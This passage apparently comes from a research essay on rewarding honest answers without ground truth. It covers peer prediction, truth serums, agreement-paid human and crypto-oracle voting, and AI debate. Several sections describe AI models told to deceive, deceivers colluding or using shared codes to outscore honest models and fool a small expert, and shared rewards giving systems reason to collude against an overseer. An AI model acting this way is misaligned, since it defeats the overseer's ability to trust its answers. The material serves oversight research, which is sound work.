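3. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first after reading the source's answer and then without it.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.
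5. The expert earns the sum of the two logarithms, which pays most if it states its real estimates.

With n participants and m experts, this takes n²m rounds. A participant earns nothing as a target, but it doesn't know which role it is playing, so it has no reason to answer differently.

In the experiments, the expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. It includes three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers measure the probability the expert assigns to the exact text of Bob's answer. Participants' answers include their reasoning and are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final conclusion does.

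In the earlier case, a system that knew C caused the fault did best by repeating its weaker partner's mistake, D. Long answers help here. When an expert scores written explanations, the better system can say that C caused the fault and that the log makes D look likely, which helps the expert predict the partner's mistake. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that a participant who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a less informed participant can't help the expert predict what a better informed one will say.

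### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The algorithm doesn't need these beliefs as input. Under this assumption, honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any player more on average.

The result that no other equilibrium pays more allows for ties. The proof uses the data processing inequality and assumes that at each equilibrium the experts read the answers the way the participants mean them. If all the participants use the same code and the experts have learned it, the participants earn as much as honest ones. An expert could conceivably learn a code, because its prompt includes examples of earlier answers. But the expert is a language model that already knows what words normally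 mean, so participants using a code would probably earn less until the expert learned it.

The second theorem drops the assumption of identical beliefs, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic, since different models learn from different data. Instead, it assumes that each player's beliefs are an independent draw from the same population of possible beliefs. It also needs two limits. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be associated with another's, and L₀ limits how far two players can differ in the probability they give to the same answer. With |𝒜| possible answers, the theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

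(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

With probability 1 − δ, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The theorem doesn't establish that this equilibrium has the highest payoffs. It also applies to a slightly different algorithm, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

The condition requires many participants and experts. With four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 of each. Even an ε of 0.1 is large, because in the review example a system that has found a problem gains only 0.18 by reporting it instead of hiding it. If the answers can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, an example the paper gives, the formula requires about 1.6 million of each. The experiments worked with a handful of models, which is consistent with the theorem because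 a sufficient condition can be far stricter than necessary. But the theorem gives the experiments little direct support, so they have to be judged on their own results.

### Recovering honest answers with a tiny expert

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law, medicine and general knowledge, and removed the answer options so models had to write their own answers. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

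For the training experiment, they first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this. For each question, they scored answers by peer prediction and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They trained the model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about 60 times fewer than the model it was helping to train.

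This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking SmolLM-135M or a judge with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. The recovery is good evidence that peer prediction can move a model back towards honest answers, but the scores came from a mostly honest group, since the participants were four copies of Llama and the researchers told only one of them to deceive. The same training did little to improve the accuracy of a Llama model that nobody had made deceptive.

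### Weaker experts and stronger participants

Ordinary judges get worse as the systems they judge get stronger, but Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction gets better. They tested experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion, some of which had instructions to give false but convincing answers, and measured how well each participant's score predicted whether it was honest. The scores became more informative as the size gap between participant and expert widened, and they still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

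Their explanation compares the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's evidence changes little. A much less capable juror has to rely on the informant, so good evidence helps a lot and misleading evidence does a lot of harm. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive informants.

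The researchers also checked whether the scores only measured similarity to an honest majority. They repeated the tests with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and saw similar trends. The trends also held for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

Other results in the same paper are less consistent. One table gives the share of questions on which the honest copy of a model scored higher than its deceptive copy. The shares range from 44% to 81%, where 50% would be chance. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters reached 80% for participants with 3 billion, which fits the pattern. But the highest share came from a 7-billion-parameter expert and participants with 1.5 billion, and the lowest came from a 3-billion-parameter expert and participants with 7 billion.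 An engineer choosing an expert would have to test several on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

### When several participants deceive together

Both theorems compare honesty with one participant changing strategy alone, and the first also compares complete equilibria. Neither covers two or three participants changing strategy together while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their theory, and they ran tests with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, telling one, two or three of them to deceive.

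| Deceivers out of four | Who scored higher with a 7-billion-parameter expert (Mistral-7B) | Who scored higher with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert (SmolLM-360M) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Honest participants | Honest participants |
| 2 | Deceivers | Honest participants |
| 3 | Deceivers | Unclear, since different analyses disagreed |

With the larger expert, deceivers outscored honest models once they made up half of the group. Training on those scores would have made the remaining honest models more deceptive.

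The smaller expert did better. In a second test with it, which was closer to the definition of equilibrium, the researchers compared a participant's score with the score it would have received if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. Honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceivers, so a participant could do better by being honest even though its deceptive rivals might still outscore it. The second test is the relevant one if the engineer trains each model on whether its own honest answers outscore its own deceptive ones, but she needs the first if she ranks the four models and keeps the best.

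These deceivers also weren't colluding as fully as they could have, because each was told to write something false and convincing but they weren't given a shared lie. Two systems that could agree on a lie, or slip an unusual phrase into every answer, would predict each other's answers much better. Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for guarantees like those in fault-tolerant computing, where a system keeps working as long as only a limited number of its parts fail.

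### Which equilibrium training reaches

Later work tests whether the size of the rewards determines where training ends up. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of adapting its answers to what the user seems to believe. The engineer has the same worry, that both systems will repeat what she already thinks. Each training question was true or false and came with the user's opinion. The model answered 64 times, each time also predicting how common "true" would be, and the researchers scored each answer against all 64, including itself.

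Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters changed its answer on 23% of test questions when the user stated an opinion. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. However, three of the four other models changed little on the same true-or-false questions.

Always answering the opposite of what the model believes earns the same average score as honesty here too. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that which strategy a model learns depends on where it starts, and that a model that can already follow instructions starts out mostly honest. To switch to always giving the opposite answer, it would have to go through a mixture of the two, which scores lower. In the review example, if each system gave the opposite answer one time in ten, the average score would fall from 0.028 to 0.008, and at one time in two it would fall to zero. Training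 that increases reward in small steps would therefore push the systems back towards honesty. It would also keep systems that started out giving opposite answers from becoming honest.

Training can get stuck more easily in another way. If all 64 answers repeat the user's opinion and all predict that everyone will, every answer scores zero. Training then favors no answer over another, so the model stops changing. One training run ended this way when the researchers removed the part of the score that rewards accurate predictions. The model gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion, so it seemed to have stopped following that opinion when judged by how often its answers changed. Only its accuracy of about 50% revealed the problem.

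Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four reward methods on the same questions, with one training run each. The last column gives the change in how often the user's opinion swayed the model's answer.

| Payment method | Can another equilibrium pay more than honesty? | Change in sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | Down 19 points |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | Yes | Up 11 points |
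| Robust version with a fixed total budget | No | No real change |
| Peer Truth Serum | Yes | Down 15 points |

Whether truth-telling was the highest-scoring equilibrium, even allowing for ties, didn't distinguish the methods that worked from those that failed. The two that worked reward an answer more the rarer it is, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this is why they worked. They warn that the robust versions also give much noisier scores, which could explain why both failed. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as using the full score, and they can't explain why.

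*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points to a deeper gap between these payment schemes and training. The theory behind the schemes usually takes a participant's goals as given and arranges things so that revealing what it knows serves those goals. Training changes the goals, and the overseer wants a system she can trust to answer honestly without payment. A system trained by peer prediction might learn to be honest, or it might learn to write whatever helps a small model predict another system's text. Both habits could earn high scores during training, but only honesty is certain to help the engineer when she asks a single system a question without paying it.

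### Honest mistakes earn full pay

The figures in the review example describe how often two systems judge a change risky, not how often it is risky. An honest answer of "risky" therefore earns an average of +0.10 whether or not the change is actually risky. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness", and that the same reward would preserve the errors of a model whose beliefs were wrong.

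The scores of Qiu and colleagues followed accuracy much more closely in some fields than in others. They compared each model's average score in a field with its average accuracy there. A negative correlation means that models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

| Field | Correlation between score and accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
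| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The correlation was 0.66 across scientific and technical fields, compared with 0.33 across the rest. Qiu and colleagues found a similar difference in how well the method resists deception, and suggest that models' background beliefs may differ less on scientific and technical subjects. Shared misconceptions could also contribute, since popular errors are most common in general knowledge, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

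For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness depended on the expert. The table compares the scores with direct judgments by a model of the same size.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

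Qiu and colleagues note that these correlations are bound to be low, because an answer is either correct or not while the scores vary continuously. That would explain a weak positive correlation, but not the negative one with the largest expert, where wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. An engineer who trusts a 7-billion-parameter model would do better to ask it which answers are right than to use peer prediction, which was the better choice only when the trusted model was very small.

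When systems share a misconception, the payments can also penalize a system that knows better. Suppose the engineer has three systems review changes, and two of them wrongly believe that a harmless library function is dangerous. Whenever a change uses it, both honestly report "risky" and earn +0.69 for matching each other. The third system knows that the function is harmless. If it says so, it loses 0.29 against each of the others. If it has learned to expect their mistake, it can instead earn +0.69 against each by also reporting "risky". With one-word reports, it can't predict their mistake for the expert without repeating it.

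## What people did when they were paid to agree

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who introduced peer prediction, argued that participants would probably settle on honesty, because they could hardly communicate and might prefer to tell the truth. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues saw little support for this conjecture and tested it in an experiment with nearly 2,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

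### The trick-or-treat experiment

Players imagined themselves as children who visit a house on Halloween without knowing which of two types it is. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player privately received one candy from the house and then told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid each player based on that player's claim and the others' claims. The instructions stressed that a player could claim either candy.

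The same three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't communicate, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each received $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. When a player got M&M's, the chance that another player had also got them rose from 45% to 59%. Under all four peer-prediction rules, a player who expected the others to be honest therefore did best by being honest.

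| Payment rule | Honest play earns | Unanimous claims earn | Where games ended up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching one other player, with M&M's paying most | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | 46% on "always M&M's", about 5% on honesty |
| Matching one other player, with both candies paying the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "always gummy bears", under 4% on honesty |
| Four players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.91 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split, none on honesty |
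| Four players, unanimity badly paid | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on "always M&M's", none on honesty |

Under the first rule, players may have favored one candy because it paid more. The second rule gave them no financial reason to prefer either candy, but they still increasingly claimed gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% against 45%). Nearly all the players who started out honest and then switched chose gummy bears, and some said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. Honest claims thus created a focal point that made later claims uninformative.

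The last rule gives the most reason to doubt that making unanimity unattractive would fix the problem. It paid honest players more than three times as much as unanimous ones. Unanimity almost disappeared, but only 16% of players were honest throughout. Players earned $0.57 a round on average, which is more than honesty would have paid. For example, if three players claim M&M's and the fourth claims gummy bears, the three earn $1.50 each and the fourth earns $0.10.

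Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they earned nothing extra for it. The payments meant to encourage honesty therefore seem to have reduced it.

People on flat pay never saw anyone else's claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of seeing those claims. Telling the truth also took no effort, since a player only had to name the candy on the screen. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better where honesty takes more effort than strategic play. They also note that a game repeated with the same partners can have equilibria that a single round does not, and propose shuffling the players between rounds.

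### Where paying for agreement worked better

Other evidence is more favorable to these methods. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec that anonymously asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Psychologists rewarded through the Bayesian Truth Serum admitted to more of them than a control group did. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) used an online platform to compare peer prediction with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and reported that the two can perform similarly. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen point to the "great empirical success" of simple mechanisms such as the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same label.

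The ESP Game is probably the best case for truth as a focal point. Players can type any word, and the picture is almost all they have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match. The candy game offered only two answers, and after a few rounds players could match the group's past claims without looking at their candy.

Later tests haven't settled the matter. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, found a 2020 attempt to use peer prediction for long-term forecasts unconvincing. It also noted that in a randomized trial on Mechanical Turk, every group's average error was larger than random guessing would give, which makes it hard to learn how the payments affected answers.

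### SchellingCoin

Cryptocurrency developers have relied on the same idea with real money at stake. A blockchain contract is a program that moves money automatically but cannot observe the outside world. If its payout depends on the price of a currency or the winner of an election, someone must supply the answer. Token-voting oracles do this by paying holders of a digital token to vote with the majority.

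In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed an early scheme for paying people to agree. His example was the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Each participant submits a scrambled version of the price, which commits them to a figure without revealing it, and later reveals the figure. A program sorts the figures and rewards everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

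He expected this to produce the right price because "the truth is arguably the most powerful Schelling point out there". He compared it to police questioning suspects in separate rooms, where the suspects can easily agree by telling the truth but can hardly coordinate on a particular lie. This is premise 3 of the argument, and his claim that everyone expects everyone else to be correct is premise 5. In his other example, two prisoners go free if they pick the same number from a list. Like Schelling's puzzles, it has no true answer.

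Buterin saw that anyone with more than half the votes could set the price. He thought someone with 49% could probably succeed too, by announcing a false figure in advance so that others followed for fear of being left out. He also worried that participants with bets on the price could nudge their figures up while staying within the rewarded range, and that others who expected this would do the same. His remedies were to define the price exactly, down to the exchange and the minute, or to round it.

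### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In theory, Buterin wrote, a holder of 1% of the votes could win by adding a tiny bribe to a false answer, but he dismissed this as absurd in practice. The next year, Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a more serious version that the computer scientist Andrew Miller had devised. Voters earn P for siding with the majority. The briber promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε, to anyone who votes falsely, but only if the majority votes truly. With P at $10 and ε at 10 cents, a voter faces these payoffs:

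| | Majority votes truly | Majority votes falsely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote truly | $10 | $0 |
| Vote falsely | $10.10 | $10 |

Voting falsely pays more in both columns. Even a voter who is certain that the bribe will fail should take it, because the briber covers the loss from being outvoted. If everyone reasons this way, the majority votes falsely, the oracle pays the voters their usual $10, and the briber owes nothing. With 100 voters, he owes $494.90 if 49 take the bribe and nothing if 51 do. He therefore needs enough money to make his promise credible, but expects to keep the money.

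One defense, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, makes voters put down large deposits and takes more from the minority the closer the vote is, so the bribe must also cover the lost deposit. In another, voters agree that 51% will vote truthfully and 49% falsely, so that the group collects the reward and much of the bribe. This arrangement collapses because each voter in the 51% earns more by switching.

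Some voters also care about honesty for its own sake. Suppose each would give up 50 cents to vote truthfully. A voter who expects a true majority then values a true vote at $10.50 and turns down the briber's $10.10. One who expects a false majority compares 50 cents with $10 and votes falsely. The preference for honesty makes truth an equilibrium again, but the false equilibrium remains. The briber can also overcome this preference by raising ε to 60 cents, which costs him nothing if he wins. Buterin acknowledged that such voting schemes might survive in practice. Bitcoin mining was open to a similar bribe but had survived, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

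### Disputed votes on Polymarket

The largest public test is UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote to settle disputed bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on real events. In March 2025, anyone could propose an outcome by staking $750, and it went to a vote only if somebody challenged it, according to CoinDesk (2025). Holders vote in proportion to their tokens. DL News reports that votes stay secret until the poll closes, that voters in the minority pay a penalty, and that UMA has settled thousands of disputes without incident.

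Traders staked about $7 million in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. Between March 24 and 25, the market's estimate of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, and it settled as "yes" although no official agreement existed. Many users blamed a single large holder of voting tokens. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) gives one actor's share of the voting power as 25%. A holder with that share would need only a third of the remaining votes to win.

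Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a different account from a Polymarket user called Tenadome. He said that nobody had manipulated the vote, and that the large holders who vote in every dispute had ignored a clarification of the question to collect their rewards and avoid the penalty. If he is right, voters could settle on the false answer without a bribe or plot, as long as each expected the others to give it. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that Polymarket conceded the market had settled too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds.

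Polymarket traders bet $242 million on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" In late June 2025, the Ukrainian president attended a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt. According to Bankless, dozens of outlets, including the BBC and The New York Times, called it a suit, but an identical market in May had settled as "no" after he wore something similar. On July 1, Polymarket said that credible reporting had not confirmed a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that 93.25% of voting power in the final vote backed "no suit" and 5.44% backed "yes". Losing bettors accused large holders of manipulation.

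Two disputes in June 2026 followed the same pattern. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and 31 but disclosed the sale on June 1, a day after the deadline of a market on whether it would sell any. Polymarket stated that nobody had confirmed the sale in time, and UMA's voters chose "no". Another market was on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal by June 15. They announced a memorandum with a 60-day ceasefire, while supporters of "yes" pointed to statements describing an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations, as the Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026) reported. The Turkish article *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı* reported more than $120 million in trading on this contract and more than 99% of voting power behind "yes" while the vote was open.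 The deal collapsed within weeks, but that doesn't show the vote was wrong, because the contract was about what the two governments had agreed, not whether the agreement would last.

### Concentrated votes and ambiguous questions

The question in the minerals dispute had a clear answer, and the vote went against it. Voters either followed a few large holders or were those holders, so spreading the tokens more widely might have helped. It would have done little for the suit question, because people who looked at the same photograph disagreed about what counts as a suit. Neither answer was plainly false, so voters could not use the truth to coordinate. They may have used the May precedent and Polymarket's own statement instead, much as Schelling's respondents used the mediator's figures. The Strategy question was also ambiguous. Everyone could establish when the sale took place, but not whether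 the sale date or the disclosure date counted.

Vote shares don't show which problem caused a result. In Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, The Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. A small holder who wants to avoid the penalty does best to guess how those wallets will vote. A 93% majority could therefore mean that nearly everyone read the question the same way, or that a few people did and the rest followed.

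The reporters also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. One voter who bets on the disputes he helps decide defended the practice by saying that voters with no stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He has an obvious interest in that view, but he identifies a real weakness. Voters who are paid for siding with the majority are paid to predict what it will choose, so research is worth the effort only if the other voters do it too.

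The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket is now adding a system that can also take outcomes from other data sources. Polymarket could then resolve questions about prices without a vote by token holders, but it can't use a price feed to decide whether a jacket and trousers count as a suit.

### What carries over to AI systems

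The drift towards "always gummy bears" is the result most likely to recur with AI systems, since training repeats the game for far more than 20 rounds. Hiding the other system's past answers wouldn't prevent it, because the rewards alone can push both systems towards whichever answer was slightly more common at the start.

Concentrated voting power can be a problem for the engineer too. If she takes a majority vote among five systems and three are copies of one model, that model decides every question on which its copies agree. Unlike UMA, she chooses who votes, so she can avoid this if she knows which systems share an origin. She also controls the rewards during training, so an outsider has little opportunity to bribe the systems. They might still gain from misleading her, but one that lies alone loses its reward for matching the others. The P + epsilon bribe works because it removes that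 risk.

It is much less clear whether the honesty of the flat-pay players would carry over to AI systems. Those players were already in the habit of being honest, and they kept to it when lying brought no reward. A model that has learned to follow instructions may start with a similar habit, but rewarding it for agreement in training can change that habit. Reputation gives people another reason to be honest, though it probably had little effect on UMA's mostly anonymous voters. It would also have little effect on an AI system unless the overseer kept a record of the system's answers and acted on it.

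The biggest difference is that UMA's voters could usually look up the answer. Anyone could read Strategy's filing or see that Ukraine had signed nothing, and bettors who lost money had good reason to complain when a vote looked wrong. UMA's thousands of uneventful settlements are therefore weak evidence about questions the overseer can't check.

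## Debate and the role of agreement on truth

The schemes described so far reward a player when its answer fits the other players' answers. Debate is a zero-sum game, so it rewards honesty only if the judge favors honest arguments.

### How the debate game works

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to win as often as it can. After training, the overseer can skip the argument and take a debater's opening answer.

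Each debater chooses which answer to defend, unlike a lawyer, who has to argue for her client. Both debaters may defend the same answer, so the rules never force either of them to lie. If both start with the true answer, they compete over who explains it better.

In one example, two debaters argue over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Other considerations, such as the beaches, never come up because each debater uses its turn on the most damaging reply. A debate can therefore stay short even when a full list of considerations would be very long.

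In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can do. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle a question if she is given a short proof. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly.

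The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is different from the claim that truth is focal. Suppose all AI systems find the truth the obvious answer, but the engineer judging the debate believes anything that quotes the error log. Truth is then focal, but a debater can still win by lying. Now suppose the systems find it most obvious to repeat what the engineer already thinks, but she drops any false belief as soon as someone shows her the flaw. An honest debater then wins even though truth isn't focal.

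Debaters also need a focal point less, because debate is a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. If the players pick their strategies from different equilibria, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. So debaters can't fail to coordinate the way two people trying to meet in New York do when one waits at Grand Central and the other at Times Square.

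In an agreement game, two systems can both say "I don't know" and collect the full reward, but in a debate, one debater can beat the other's unjustified "I don't know" by giving a useful answer and defending it. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward "I don't know" only when the debater can show that nobody could settle the question in the time available.

### Truth against the judge's favourite falsehood

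A small game shows when debaters would choose the truth. Each debater gives either the true answer or the false answer that does best with the judge. If they give the same answer, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the debater giving the true answer wins with probability q. The table gives each debater's chance of winning, with Alice's first.

| | Bob tells the truth | Bob gives the falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
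| Alice tells the truth | 0.5, 0.5 | q, 1 − q |
| Alice gives the falsehood | 1 − q, q | 0.5, 0.5 |

Suppose q is 0.7. If Bob tells the truth, Alice wins 50% of the time by telling the truth and 30% by lying. If Bob lies, she wins 70% of the time by telling the truth and 50% by lying. Truth is better for her either way, and the same is true for Bob, so the only equilibrium is for both to tell the truth. By the same reasoning, when q is below one half, the only equilibrium is for both to lie. When q is exactly one half, neither debater's choice affects the chances of winning, so any pair of choices is an equilibrium.

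The two debaters agree both when q is 0.7 and when it is 0.3, so the engineer can't infer q from their agreement. To find out, she would have to take questions whose answers she knows, assign one debater to argue for the truth and the other for a falsehood, and count how often each one wins.

An average from such a test can mislead her, because q varies between questions. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of the time on nine tenths of her questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which averages to 75%. Debaters who can tell the two kinds of question apart will both give the false answer on the last tenth. Debaters who can't will do better by always telling the truth. More perceptive debaters would therefore give her more false answers.

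One reason q might be low is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with something false that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving more weight to the better ones, or at least learning which questions people judge badly.

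Training can also change q. Once both debaters are honest, neither encounters lies, and they may lose the ability to refute them. A debater that went back to lying would then win for a while. Irving and colleagues list this cycle as a concern. Training against a mixture of earlier opponents sometimes prevents it, but is not guaranteed to.

### Paying debaters to agree

Rewarding debaters for agreeing would save the engineer from having to judge, and it might seem to encourage both debaters to be honest. Suppose each debater's payoff is its chance of winning, plus a bonus b if the two answers match.

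Two debaters who both give the falsehood now earn 0.5 + b each. One that switches to the truth earns q. Neither has a reason to switch if

b ≥ q − 0.5

With q at 0.7, a bonus of 0.2 is enough, which is a fifth of the reward for a win. Telling the truth together is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. The game has stopped being zero-sum, and each debater has to guess what the other will do. When b is above q − 0.5, truth is the better choice only for a debater that expects the other to tell the truth with probability greater than

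1/2 − (q − 0.5) / (2b)

| Bonus for agreeing (q = 0.7) | How likely the other debater must be to tell the truth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Any probability will do |
| 0.3 | More than 17% |
| 0.5 | More than 30% |
| 1.0 | More than 40% |

As the bonus grows, the threshold approaches 50%, its value in a pure agreement game with two answers, so the engineer would again have to hope that truth is focal.

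Irving and colleagues considered a similar change, rewarding both debaters for joint honesty, because training AI systems to be convincing sounds like training them to deceive. But the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the debaters could "make statements that sound consistent but are both lies". Irving and colleagues therefore kept the game adversarial. More generally, any reward that two AI systems share gives them a reason to collude against the overseer, whether or not she intended it.

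### Making the liar commit to a story

The experiment with handwritten digits described earlier gives some idea of how much the rules can change q. The researchers assigned the debaters' sides, whereas debaters in the full game choose their own answers. The researchers reasoned that if the honest program beats any liar, honesty must be the best strategy.

The judge was first trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels and then kept fixed. It was right 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. The debaters were search programs that could query the judge without limit while planning their moves, so they model very strong opponents. The table shows how often the honest program won.

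| Pixels revealed | Who moved first | Liar could change its story | Liar had to commit to one digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Honest program | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest program | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If every image had the average q, a bonus of about 0.10 would make a shared falsehood stable in the four-pixel game without commitment, compared with about 0.35 with commitment. The engineer could copy the commitment rule with little effort by making each system state its answer and main reason before the argument starts.

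Most of the lies that still worked were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. On random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, so an ordinary test of the judge wouldn't have revealed the weakness that the liars found. An engineer could miss her own weaknesses in the same way if she checks how often she is fooled by chance and assumes that a skilled opponent will fool her in the same places.

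### Requiring every equilibrium to be truthful

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to a true answer, whatever the facts are, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which equilibrium the debaters reach. They then study when a simple debate meets this standard.

In one model of debate, the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a particular change caused a fault. Each debater states a number, and then they take turns revealing N facts each. They gain nothing by lying about a fact, because the judge can check one and punish a false claim. The judge updates her belief correctly after each fact. At the end, each debater's score is the distance from her belief to its opponent's answer, minus the distance from her belief to its own answer.

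This game often has many equilibria. The judge's belief ends at one value if the second speaker wants it to be high and at another if they want it to be low. Kovařík and Carey prove that every answer between these two values is optimal.

Suppose the engineer asks whether a setting has changed since yesterday. It has if the log contains an odd number of "flip" entries. The log has 14 entries, and at least four are flips, but she thinks each has only a 1% chance of being one. Each debater can show her two facts. After seeing one flip, she is about 90% sure that the setting has changed. After a second, she is about 90% sure that it hasn't. The last speaker can always show her either another flip or something irrelevant, and so decides what she ends up believing. Every answer from about 10% to about 90% is optimal for both debaters, so the payoffs give them no reason to prefer answers nearer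 the truth.

A debate can also go wrong when it has only one optimal answer. Suppose the judge asks whether a program passed all 12 of its tests. It did, but she starts out thinking each test was as likely to fail as to pass. Each debater can show her ten facts. The honest one shows ten passes, and the other shows nothing relevant. Two tests remain unseen, so she ends up 25% sure that the program passed them all. The only optimal answer is 25%, although the correct one is 100%. If each debater could show 12 facts, the honest one could prove its case alone. Kovařík and Carey show that a debate is truth-promoting if the question depends on no more facts than each debater can show, but that if it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as possible.

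A dishonest debater can also use up its opponent's turns. It might reveal that last night's backup failed, which forces the honest debater to spend a turn showing that a second backup ran an hour later. The two facts cancel out, but the honest debater has lost a turn it needed for something else.

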